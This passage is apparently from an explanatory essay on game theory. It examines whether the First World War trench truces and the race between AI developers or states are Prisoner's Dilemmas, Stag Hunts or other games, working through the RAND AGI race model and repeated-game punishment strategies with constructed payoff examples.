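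Much of the history of these truces fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. Soldiers retaliated when the enemy broke a truce. They also showed that they could do harm if they chose to. German snipers, for example, fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. Battalions changed places about every eight days, which could have ended the truces, but the men leaving explained the local understanding to the men arriving. Gunners were less exposed to retaliation and had less to gain from a truce, so the infantry took care to stay on good terms with them.

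The most striking evidence is how the truces ended. Headquarters could not tell which soldiers were missing their targets on purpose. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. Then commanders began ordering parties of ten to two hundred men to raid enemy trenches. Nobody could fake a raid, because it produced either prisoners or casualties. Battalions could no longer choose restraint or keep their retaliation small, and according to Axelrod, this destroyed the truces.

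### What the game misses

Northcott and Alexandrova agree that many of these details are consistent with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But they think consistency is far too weak a test, since the details are presumably also consistent with the law of gravity.

Other details fit Tit for Tat badly. If both sides play it and make no mistakes, nobody ever breaks a truce, but soldiers broke them often. The other side usually replied two or three times as strongly. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, adds that under Tit for Tat one breach should set off an endless chain of retaliation, whereas the soldiers contained it. Seiyama keeps the repeated game but replaces Tit for Tat with more tolerant or contrite strategies. Theorists had independent reasons to favour such strategies when players sometimes misread each other. Still, Seiyama picked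 them after seeing what the soldiers did, so the explanation needs further evidence.

The soldiers also came to think of the truces in moral terms. Once, a salvo of shells arrived while British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets. A German climbed back up to apologise, said he hoped no one was hurt, and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod sees moral regret in the apology, as well as a wish to avoid retaliation, and says that cooperating had changed the soldiers' payoffs. If so, they may no longer have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

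The largest gap in the explanation is why many places had no truces. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. Repetition can't explain the difference by itself, because constant fighting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Ashworth attributes it to the different attitudes and incentives of elite and non-elite units, with truces occurring overwhelmingly between non-elite units. He traces many breaches to the different incentives of gunners and infantry, and to hotheads whom their units could not control. Truces also broke down because of friction between front-line and other troops, and because each side dug tunnels under the other's trenches.

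The game treats each side as one player, so it leaves out some of the soldiers' cleverest tactics. Infantrymen under shellfire would persuade their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press the enemy's gunners to stop. This worked better than aiming at the distant guns. Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that Ashworth's historical analysis, not the game, explains the truces.

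### Whether it was a Prisoner's Dilemma at all

In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2008) makes a more basic objection, that the soldiers were not generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated or otherwise, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. A soldier who shoots gives away his position. If holding fire is safer, he has no short-term reason to shoot, and we need no special theory to explain why he doesn't.

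A constructed example shows how much depends on this. Suppose mutual restraint has a payoff of 0 and being under fire subtracts 5. Shooting to kill brings some gain because it weakens the enemy and some loss because it exposes the shooter.

| | Gain from weakening the enemy | Cost of exposing oneself | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Axelrod sees it | 3 | 1 | 2, 0, −3, −5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
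| As Gelman sees it | 1 | 3 | −2, 0, −7, −5 | Harmony |

Truces could arise in both games, so we can't tell from them which game the soldiers were in. If it was Harmony, we have to explain why anybody fought, as Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) points out. Gelman answers, in a post on the politics site Good Authority, that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot.

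The evidence doesn't settle the matter. In *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), the political scientist Joanne Gowa quotes Ashworth's remark that soldiers improved their chances of survival by restricting aggression. But Ashworth is describing fire in both directions, so his remark supports only R > P, which is true in both rows of the table. The snipers' displays of marksmanship count somewhat against Harmony, in which neither side needs deterring, although pressure from commanders could have given each side a reason to deter the other. The two sides of the debate may also be describing different players, since a soldier who fires takes the risk himself, while his whole battalion benefits from a weaker enemy.

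People can easily classify the same case as a Prisoner's Dilemma for different reasons. The philosopher Ian Hacking, reviewing Axelrod's book in *The New York Review of Books*, agreed that the soldiers were in one. But he supposed that a side that shot alone would win outright, whereas Axelrod supposed only that it would be better placed in a later battle. Neither estimated how much a battalion would have gained by shooting alone.

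### Whether the trenches are a fair example

Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* presents its chapter on trench warfare as an attempt to explain how the truces began, lasted and broke down. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, he recalls thinking of the trenches as a good illustration with little persuasive value, because he had picked them out of a huge number of historical events. Many readers found them compelling evidence anyway, but a case chosen because it fits a theory doesn't show how often the theory fits.

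Northcott and Alexandrova take the chapter's continued use in textbooks as a sign that better examples are scarce. They find a similar shortage in biology. They quote Clements and Stephens, who wrote in 1995 that there was no evidence of unrelated animals cooperating where the payoffs were known to be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2002, Johnson and colleagues allowed one exception, a study of a virus.

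One of Axelrod's favourite examples shows why biologists disagree. Sticklebacks swim up to a pike, often in pairs, to find out how dangerous it is. Manfred Milinski used a mirror to make a lone stickleback appear to have a companion, and the fish usually went closer to a dummy pike when the companion kept up than when it hung back. Johnson and colleagues doubted that this apparent reciprocity involved a Prisoner's Dilemma. A pike is much less efficient when it has two targets, and going in pairs more than halves the danger. A fish might therefore be safer keeping up with its companion than letting it go ahead alone, in which case T would not exceed R.

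### Defences of the game

Many people would defend the game as a *heuristic*, something that helps people find explanations even if it doesn't provide one. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that it sometimes does help, and mention research on entrepreneurs and the investors who fund them. But they argue that it added nothing in the case of the trenches, because the soldiers already understood reciprocity. One soldier wrote a story in which British troops, ordered to raid, visit the Germans with a stray dog and some money and ask for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse but offer a fresh corpse, headquarters is satisfied, and nobody gets hurt. Northcott and Alexandrova also think the game did some harm by drawing attention away from how truces began and why most of the front had none.

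This reply is only partly convincing. If the soldiers already reasoned about reciprocity, historians got no new hypothesis from the game, but reciprocity may still have helped cause the truces. Ashworth himself assumes that it did. The stronger objection is that reciprocity explains only part of what happened and doesn't require the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Others value the game as a concept that organises many different cases. Northcott and Alexandrova answer that a general model is worth having if it explains those cases or helps researchers to explain them, and that only detailed study of the cases can show whether it does. They respond similarly to people who cite the thousands of laboratory experiments. Much of that work is about influences that the game leaves out, such as friendship between the players, and laboratory results may not apply to banks or armies. The game is also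 no guide to what people ought to do unless they really are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Defenders can still claim that the game offers a how-possibly explanation by showing that enemies who care nothing for each other could keep a truce out of self-interest if they expect to meet again. That would correct anyone who thought a truce required friendship. Northcott and Alexandrova deny that such insight has value of its own without an explanation, except perhaps as a heuristic. Reutlinger and colleagues would disagree, because they think how-possibly understanding has respectable uses.

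Defenders can also say that a precise mistake is easier to find. The book stated that T exceeds R and gave a reason, so Gelman could challenge the claim. Finding that a case is not a Prisoner's Dilemma can be informative too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases, partly to the countries not being in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Evidence that a game explains a case

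Suppose two petrol stations on the same road both cut their prices and earn less than before. A Prisoner's Dilemma easily fits this story. To find out whether it explains the price cuts, we would need to know who sets the prices and what each station would have earned in each of the four outcomes. In this invented example, the accounts show the following weekly profits, in thousands.

| | Other station's price is high | Other station's price is low |
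|---|---|---|
| **This station's price is high** | 10 | 5 |
| **This station's price is low** | 13 | 7 |

These are the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma if the owners' goal is profit. The figures come from the stations' accounts, which include weeks when only one station had cut its price. If we had instead inferred from the price cuts that cutting must have been profitable, the game would fit whatever the owners did. The accounts also rule out Deadlock, since both stations earn more when both prices are high than when both are low.

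The owners might still have cut their prices for another reason, such as a fall in the wholesale price of petrol. Messages from before the cuts could show whether they expected to win customers from each other. Explanations they gave afterwards would be weaker evidence, because by then they might have had reasons to make themselves look good.

An even better test would be to see whether behavior changes when the payoffs do. Suppose the council builds a barrier down the middle of the road, so that drivers can no longer cross to the cheaper station. A station that cuts its price now gains few customers and earns less on each sale. If the owners had been cutting prices to take each other's customers, they should stop, and if they don't, the cuts probably have another cause.

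Such a change is most informative when little else changes with it. The raids are weaker evidence than they first appear because they at once took away the battalions' choice to hold back, destroyed trust between the two sides, and gave soldiers a motive to avenge dead friends.

We should also look at places where the outcome didn't occur. If other pairs of stations have the same payoffs but keep their prices high, the payoffs alone don't explain the price cuts, and we have to find out what differs between the pairs. Ashworth made this kind of comparison between units that kept truces and units that did not.

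## Which game describes a race between developers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that careful AI development may be a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. They imagine several companies working on similar systems, with more to gain from coming first than second. A company that moves staff and money from testing to development improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others can recover their places by doing the same. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but every system is riskier.

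Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't usually race to skip safety checks. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. They expect weaker pressure on AI companies, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

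The paper leaves open whether a race will produce a collective action problem at all, and it doesn't claim that AI companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its definition of such a problem requires only that each company does better by defecting *given what it expects the others to do*, so a Stag Hunt between developers who mistrust each other would also qualify. Later versions of the claim can sound stronger. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a problem closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices.

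### RAND's model with a single accident cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the simplest version of the game, two countries each choose a pace of development once, without knowing the other's choice. The baseline pace leaves time to reduce risks, and the accelerated pace gives that work less priority.

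Exactly one country develops AGI first and gets A. The other adopts AGI later and gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, new weapons and war between great powers.

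Treating the baseline pace as cooperating, the expected payoffs are:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, from 50% to 1 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so the country's *acceleration gain*, before subtracting any accident cost, is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The other three payoffs are T = R + g − c, P = R − c and S = R − g − c.

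If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating gains the first country g but adds the accident loss c, so the country is better off accelerating only when g is larger than c. If the rival accelerates, the first country bears c whatever it does, so it is always better off accelerating to gain g. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when g exceeds c and a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, when c exceeds g.

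In a made-up example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Then R is 6, and g is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Accident cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag Hunt |

In the second row, neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 1 instead of 3. Askell and colleagues show that, in general, cooperating is better when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P, where p is the chance that the other player cooperates. In this model, the rule simplifies to p > g/c. Since g is 2 and c is 3, holding back is better only if a country is more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back too.

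The ratio g/c is more informative than the name of the game. A country needs a little over 10% confidence in its rival when c is 20, and more than 95% when c is 2.1. The second case is technically a Stag Hunt, but two wary countries would probably act as they would in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Once c falls below 2, the ratio exceeds 1 and even complete confidence is not enough.

Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the United States and China to share information and check on each other. In the Stag Hunt, convincing evidence that the rival is holding back is enough for a country to hold back too. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a country with the same evidence would accelerate, so checking helps only if the countries can also punish a breach. Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, so the payoffs before then also matter.

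### From countries to companies

The RAND model assumes that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. We could call the players companies and keep the same algebra, but several of the model's assumptions about countries would then have to hold for companies.

Being first would have to be an advantage overall. A company that leads may secure scarce hardware and talent, and its customers may find it costly to switch. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that the advantages of arriving later are often larger, and they describe their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. If B is larger than A, g is negative. In a constructed case, setting A to 5, B to 7, x to 0.25 and c to 1 gives T = 4.5, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 5.5. The game is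 then Harmony, in which neither company would hurry.

Companies would also have to bear the cost of accidents. A government has reason to count harm to all its citizens, but a profit-driven company counts only what it loses in sales, reputation, fines and lawsuits, and it can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose accelerating does expected harm of 30 to the public but costs each company only 1. The companies are then in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first row of the table. If new liability rules raise each company's cost to 3, they move to the Stag Hunt in the second row. The expected harm to the public is still 30, but neither row includes it.

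We can't tell from the companies' payoffs whether cooperation between them is good for anyone else. In a price war, the companies would all be better off if they cooperated, but their customers would be worse off. Askell and colleagues single out races on safety because the public can lose from them along with the companies.

The game also depends on which companies bear the cost. In the RAND model, a careful player bears as much of it as a careless one. That may be realistic for an accident that discredits the whole industry, but a fine falls on the company that broke the rules. Suppose that in the constructed example with a cost of 3, only companies that accelerate bear it. A careful company facing an accelerating rival then gets 4 instead of 1, which is more than the 3 it would get by accelerating too. This changes the game from a Stag Hunt to Harmony, and the companies no longer need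 to trust each other.

Finally, the RAND model has one winner and a definite finish. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race, each trying to stay ahead of the others. The game would then describe a single release at best. They also doubt that AI companies are driven only by profit. They make that assumption mainly to study a worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

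### When two accelerating players are worse than one

Hawk-Dove can't arise in the RAND model as long as accidents are harmful. It requires T > R, which means g > c, and S > P, which means g < 0. Then c would have to be negative, which would make accidents beneficial. Abraham and colleagues suggest in their appendix that Hawk-Dove could also arise if the slower country is likelier to win and coming second is worth more than coming first. But those two reversals cancel out and leave g positive, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

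The single accident cost is one of the assumptions that Abraham and colleagues suggest changing, since two players accelerating might be more dangerous than one. In the following constructed extension, each player pays c₁ if one accelerates and c₂ if both do. The payoffs become:

- T = R + g − c₁
- S = R − g − c₁
- P = R − c₂

If the rival holds back, a developer does better by accelerating when c₁ is less than g. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too still adds g but raises the accident loss from c₁ to c₂, so the developer does better by accelerating only when c₂ − c₁ is less than g. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four games. All the examples use R = 6 and g = 2.

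| Condition | c₁, c₂ | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ and c₂ − c₁ are both below g | 1, 2 | 7, 6, 4, 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Only c₂ − c₁ is below g | 3, 4 | 5, 6, 2, 1 | Stag Hunt |
| Only c₁ is below g | 1, 4 | 7, 6, 2, 3 | Hawk-Dove |
| Neither is below g | 3, 6 | 5, 6, 0, 1 | Harmony |

In the Hawk-Dove row, a company whose rival is accelerating gets 3 by staying careful and 2 by speeding up, so it would rather lose the race than add to the danger. If its rival stays careful, it gets 7 by speeding up and 6 by staying careful. Each company therefore wants to be the one that accelerates, and it can gain by convincing the other that it will go fast no matter what. In games of this kind, unlike in a Stag Hunt, a player has less reason to cooperate the more confident it is that the other will, an exception that Askell and colleagues mention in their footnotes.

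Hawk-Dove requires g to lie above c₁ and below c₂ − c₁, which is possible only if c₂ is more than twice c₁. If two companies each cut their tests short, but their risks are independent and a second catastrophe would add little to the first, c₂ is slightly less than twice c₁, which rules out Hawk-Dove. Something else would have to make the combined cost more than double when both accelerate. For example, the two systems might share a flaw that a careful company would have found in time to warn the other.

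Another constructed variation gives a Stag Hunt. In the RAND model, the accident cost applies even when the careful country wins. In this variation, only the winner's system can cause an accident, and a hurried winner brings an expected cost of 4. If only one player accelerates, it wins 75% of the time, so c₁ is 0.75 × 4 = 3. If both accelerate, the winner has always hurried, so c₂ is 4. These are the numbers in the Stag Hunt row.

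*A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a 2018 essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, had already derived several games from a single set of formulas. It starts from what two countries believe about AI's benefits and harms, and assumes that harm is most likely when both defect from a joint safety agreement. In its Hawk-Dove example, a country gets 4.1 for defecting alone (T), 3.6 if both cooperate (R), −0.9 for cooperating alone (S) and −4 if both defect (P). The benefits produce this game, since the harm when both defect is less than double the harm when one does. A country that defects alone keeps its share of the joint programme's benefits and adds 5 from its own programme. If the other country has already defected, a country that defects gives up that share, so its benefits rise by only 0.5 overall.

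The same essay has an example of Deadlock, with T at about 10.1, P at 4.9, R at 3.1 and S at 1.0. Both countries are optimistic about AI, and each expects the full benefit if it develops AI alone, whereas the agreement would make them split it. So they prefer racing to cooperating. This can't happen in the RAND model, where only one country can be first and a race between them only lowers their payoffs.

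### The claim that the race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma

Arguments for racing often assume that restraint would be too risky even for those who want it. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He expected the United States and China to see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently, and he thought a treaty would be too easy to break out of. In 2026, Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view he was answering, building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

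*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and replies with a small model. Two sides each decide whether to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning. A side that wins with its AI under control gets W, and the other gets −W. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, and then both sides get D, a large negative number.

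With building as defecting, the payoffs are:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- P = qD, because the equal chances of winning and losing W cancel out
- S = −(1 − q)W + qD

P exceeds S by (1 − q)W, so if one side builds, the other does better to build too, unless catastrophe is certain. If one side refrains, building is better for the other only when (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss, which means q < W/(W + |D|). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below that threshold and a Stag Hunt above it.

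If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The next table shows a check of this threshold using hypothetical payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | On the boundary |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag Hunt |

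Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

Despite their titles, the post and the RAND report use nearly the same model. With g = (1 − q)W and c = q|D|, the post's payoffs are R + g − c, R − c and R − g − c, exactly as in the RAND report. In the RAND report, though, cooperating means developing AGI more slowly, and one country still gets it, while in the post it means not building superintelligence at all. A government could reasonably accept the first and reject the second.

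The trust rule also carries over. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, each side must be more than 44% sure that the other will refrain. At 11%, just above the threshold, it must be about 90% sure. The post says that an agreement is feasible in the game-theoretic sense anywhere above the threshold, and that verification and assurance are the hard part. They are very hard close to the threshold, because each side must be so sure of the other.

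The author also notes that fear of losing can't turn this Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the threshold between them compares building alone with both sides refraining, and a side loses the race in neither case. But fear of losing does raise the trust required. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, a loss of 50 instead of 10 raises it from 44% to 71%. So Aschenbrenner's worry about being left behind still matters a great deal if neither side can see what the other is doing.

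### Deadlock, Harmony and the replies

In footnotes and in the comments, the post's author considers what happens if losing is less bad than winning is good. The game then becomes Deadlock if the chance of catastrophe is low enough. Suppose winning is still worth 10 and catastrophe −90, but losing is worth −2. If both sides build and keep control, each gets 4 on average, compared with 0 if both refrain. This gain outweighs the risk of catastrophe when the chance of catastrophe is below about 4.3%. At 2%, T is about 8, P is 2.1, R is 0 and S is −3.8. Between 4.3% and 10% the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 10% it is a Stag Hunt as before. Two governments that each thought they could live with the other's victory might therefore reject a treaty even if both could trust it.

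Leaving out the risk can have the same effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is Deadlock. Unsafe choices also build up a risk of losing everything by the end of the race. Over the whole race, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe option each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss, which is less than 59 once the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%.

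One reader of the post objected that winning could be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, because the winner might use the resources of much of the universe. The threshold would then be 50% or higher. The reader doubted that real leaders think on that scale, but added that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author answered that government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might be. If so, a company's head could face a Prisoner's Dilemma while a government faces a Stag Hunt, even if the technology and their estimates of the danger are the same.

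Another reader proposed a game in which any attempt to build AI is equally disastrous for everyone. The author replied that his model produces this case, a borderline form of Harmony, only when catastrophe is certain. He added that Harmony could apply across a wide range of probabilities if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

An illustrative calculation shows how wide that range could be. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90, and each system built has its own independent chance q of causing a catastrophe. If q is 20%, the chance of catastrophe when both sides build is 36%, so P falls from −18 to −32.4 while S stays at −26. A side whose rival is building now does better to refrain, because the added danger from its own system outweighs what it could gain by winning. The game is a Stag Hunt only when q is between 10% and about 11%. Above that it is Harmony,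 and neither side needs assurance that the other will refrain.

### What the disagreement is about

In a reply to *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*, a reader suggested that some people who call the race a Prisoner's Dilemma may just mean that what you should do depends on what others do. That describes the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove much better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one choice is best whatever others do.

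Others mean the exact claim, and they disagree about the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the case for racing implies a Prisoner's Dilemma. They reject that case because they think that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the prize, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The last objection doesn't fit any of the tables above, because one player's decision can't affect the other's in a game with simultaneous choices. It is therefore a reason to use a different kind of game.

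In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that a race for that advantage would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, another name for the Stag Hunt. In the terms of the RAND model, they accept that g is very large but claim that c is larger.

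Companies are hurrying, but several of the games would lead to the same behavior, and the companies might be wrong about what they stand to gain. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for selfish reasons. She compares the situation to chess champions playing aggressively although they aren't in a tournament.

The way a choice is described can determine which game it is called before anyone knows the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt. In its scenario about autonomous weapons, a defence minister says that accelerating alone is the best outcome, so the Prisoner's Dilemma label is correct. But a company deciding whether to finish its tests could be described as taking part in a capability race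 or as adopting a safe practice, and we can't tell which game fits without knowing its payoffs.

Two people can agree on all the algebra and still name different games because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe, and developers can disagree about it too. Suppose the payoffs are again 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for catastrophe, and one developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 20%. The first is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and builds whatever the other does. The second is in a Stag Hunt and would refrain if the first did. But it expects the first to build, so it builds too, because its expected payoff is then −18 rather than −26. By its own estimate, each would have been better off if both had refrained.

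The post's author argues that the heads of the leading companies already take the danger seriously enough for cooperation with China to be possible. He reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI calls it "not zero". These statements give at most one of the numbers in the model. For someone who puts the chance at 10%, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good, on the threshold if it is nine times as bad, and a Stag Hunt if it is twenty times as bad. Even in that last case, the trust rule requires 45% confidence that the other side will refrain, and an estimate of the danger from AI does not measure that confidence.

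## Races played over many rounds

A developer that cuts its tests short for one release will probably face the same rivals at the next, and they can respond. The one-shot games leave this out. In a *repeated game*, the players face the same choice repeatedly, and each can base its next decision on what the other did before. Modeling Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection that racing makes opponents more likely to race requires a repeated game.

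### The threat of later punishment

Suppose two developers play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and after each round there is a probability p of another. Both follow a rule called the *grim trigger*: finish the tests until the other developer releases early, then release early in every remaining round.

A developer that breaks the rule gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1. In each later round it gets 2 instead of 3, a loss of 1. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so keeping to the rule is better when that number is greater than one, or p is above one half. At p = 0.9 a developer expects nine more rounds and would lose 9 to gain 1. Cooperation doesn't require the developers to care about each other or sign an agreement. The threat to release early in every later round is believable, because releasing early is the best reply to a rival that always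 does so.

Impatience has the same effect as doubt about whether there will be another round. If a company values next year's payoffs at 80% of this year's, and sees a 90% chance that the competition will continue, it should weight next year's payoffs at 72% of this year's.

The threat of retaliation stops working when both sides know which round is last. In the ten-day trench example, a battalion facing Tit for Tat got 30 by holding its fire throughout. It could get 31 by shooting on the tenth day, when no time remains for retaliation. If both sides see this, they will both shoot on the tenth day whatever happens earlier, so neither has anything to lose by shooting on the ninth, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues note that when the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only equilibrium is defection throughout.

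That conclusion can fail if the players are even slightly uncertain of each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that cooperation can then survive almost to the end of a long game, even when the players know when it will end. A small chance that a rival really does prefer to cooperate can be enough.

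The *folk theorem* in their title is the main general result about repeated games. If the game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player averages more than it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to hurt it. In the developers' game, a developer can always guarantee itself 2 by releasing early. Both developers get 3 if they finish the tests in every round, so patient developers can sustain this as an equilibrium.

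They can also sustain other outcomes. For example, A might release early in every third round while B always finishes its tests. A then averages 3.33 and B averages 2.33. B has a reason to accept this if the alternative is 2 in every round. Both developers releasing early in every round is also an equilibrium. Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem therefore shows that developers who keep meeting could cooperate, but it doesn't establish whether they will.

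### When winning ends the game

Abraham and colleagues think the standard repeated game leaves out a critical feature of AGI, which is that it is developed only once and the game then ends. In each round of their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. With probability p, neither develops AGI, both collect an interim return from their existing AI, and the race continues. With probability 1 − p, one of them develops AGI, and both get the payoffs of RAND's one-shot game.

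The interim returns to a country are:

| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pace** | C | E |
| **Accelerated pace** | F | D |

When AGI arrives, each country expects R if both kept to the baseline pace in that round and R − c if both accelerated, where c is the loss from accidents. A country that accelerated alone expects R + g − c, where g is the gain from accelerating.

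Suppose first that each country picks a pace at the start and keeps it until AGI arrives. The race has p/(1 − p) interim rounds on average, so two countries at the baseline pace expect R + [p/(1 − p)]C each. A country that accelerates alone expects R + g − c + [p/(1 − p)]F. If g is larger than c, which makes the one-shot game a Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back can be the better choice only if C is larger than F, meaning that careful development already brings greater benefits in the interim rounds.

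The grim trigger relaxes this requirement. The comparison is between two plans:

1. If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each expects R + [p/(1 − p)]C, as before.
2. If one accelerates, AGI arrives in that round with probability 1 − p, and the country expects R + g − c.
3. With probability p, AGI does not arrive. The country collects F, and from then on both accelerate, which is worth R − c + [p/(1 − p)]D.
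4. Weighting the second and third steps by their probabilities and adding them gives R − c + (1 − p)g + p(F − D) + [p/(1 − p)]D.

Keeping to the baseline pace is therefore better when

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the peace. It will bear the accident cost c for certain, because somebody will now reach AGI at the accelerated pace, and it gets D instead of C in later rounds. The right side is what it gains, which is a better chance of winning if the race ends immediately and one round of F instead of D if it doesn't.

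As a constructed example, let g be 2, c be 1, C be 1, D be 0.5 and F be 1.5.

| Chance that the race continues (p) | Average length of the race | Loss from accelerating | Gain from accelerating | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 5.5 | 1.1 | Holds |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 1.5 | 1.5 | On the boundary |
| 0.2 | 1.25 rounds | 1.125 | 1.8 | Fails |

In the bottom row, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in the same round that a country breaks the peace, and then nobody is left to punish it. If p is zero, the condition becomes c > g, which separates the Stag Hunt from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the one-shot game.

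Abraham and colleagues conclude that if p is close enough to 1, stable cooperation is possible whenever C is larger than D. They also point out that punishment can work only if countries can detect defection. In the example, suppose a country can accelerate for several rounds before the other finds out. When p is 0.9, cooperation survives only if the rival responds after six rounds or fewer. When p is 0.6, the rival has to respond after one round.

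The threat must also be one that a country would carry out. Suppose E is 0.8, so a careful country does fairly well in the interim even while its rival races. At p = 0.9, a country that accelerates in reply gives up an expected 2.7 in interim returns to raise its expected payoff at the finish by 2. It would do better to stay at the baseline pace, and a rival who knew this would have no reason to fear the trigger. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case in a footnote by assuming that accelerating is the best reply to a rival that always accelerates.

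They also keep p the same in every round, and list this as a limitation of the model. If AGI gets closer as knowledge accumulates, p will fall. If both countries know that p will be 0.2 from some round onwards, the grim trigger will stop working at that point and both will accelerate. In the round before, neither will have any future cooperation to protect, so both will accelerate then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, as it did in the trenches. Uncertainty about when p will fall might prevent this, much as uncertainty about the enemy's payoffs did.

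### A race to a finishing line

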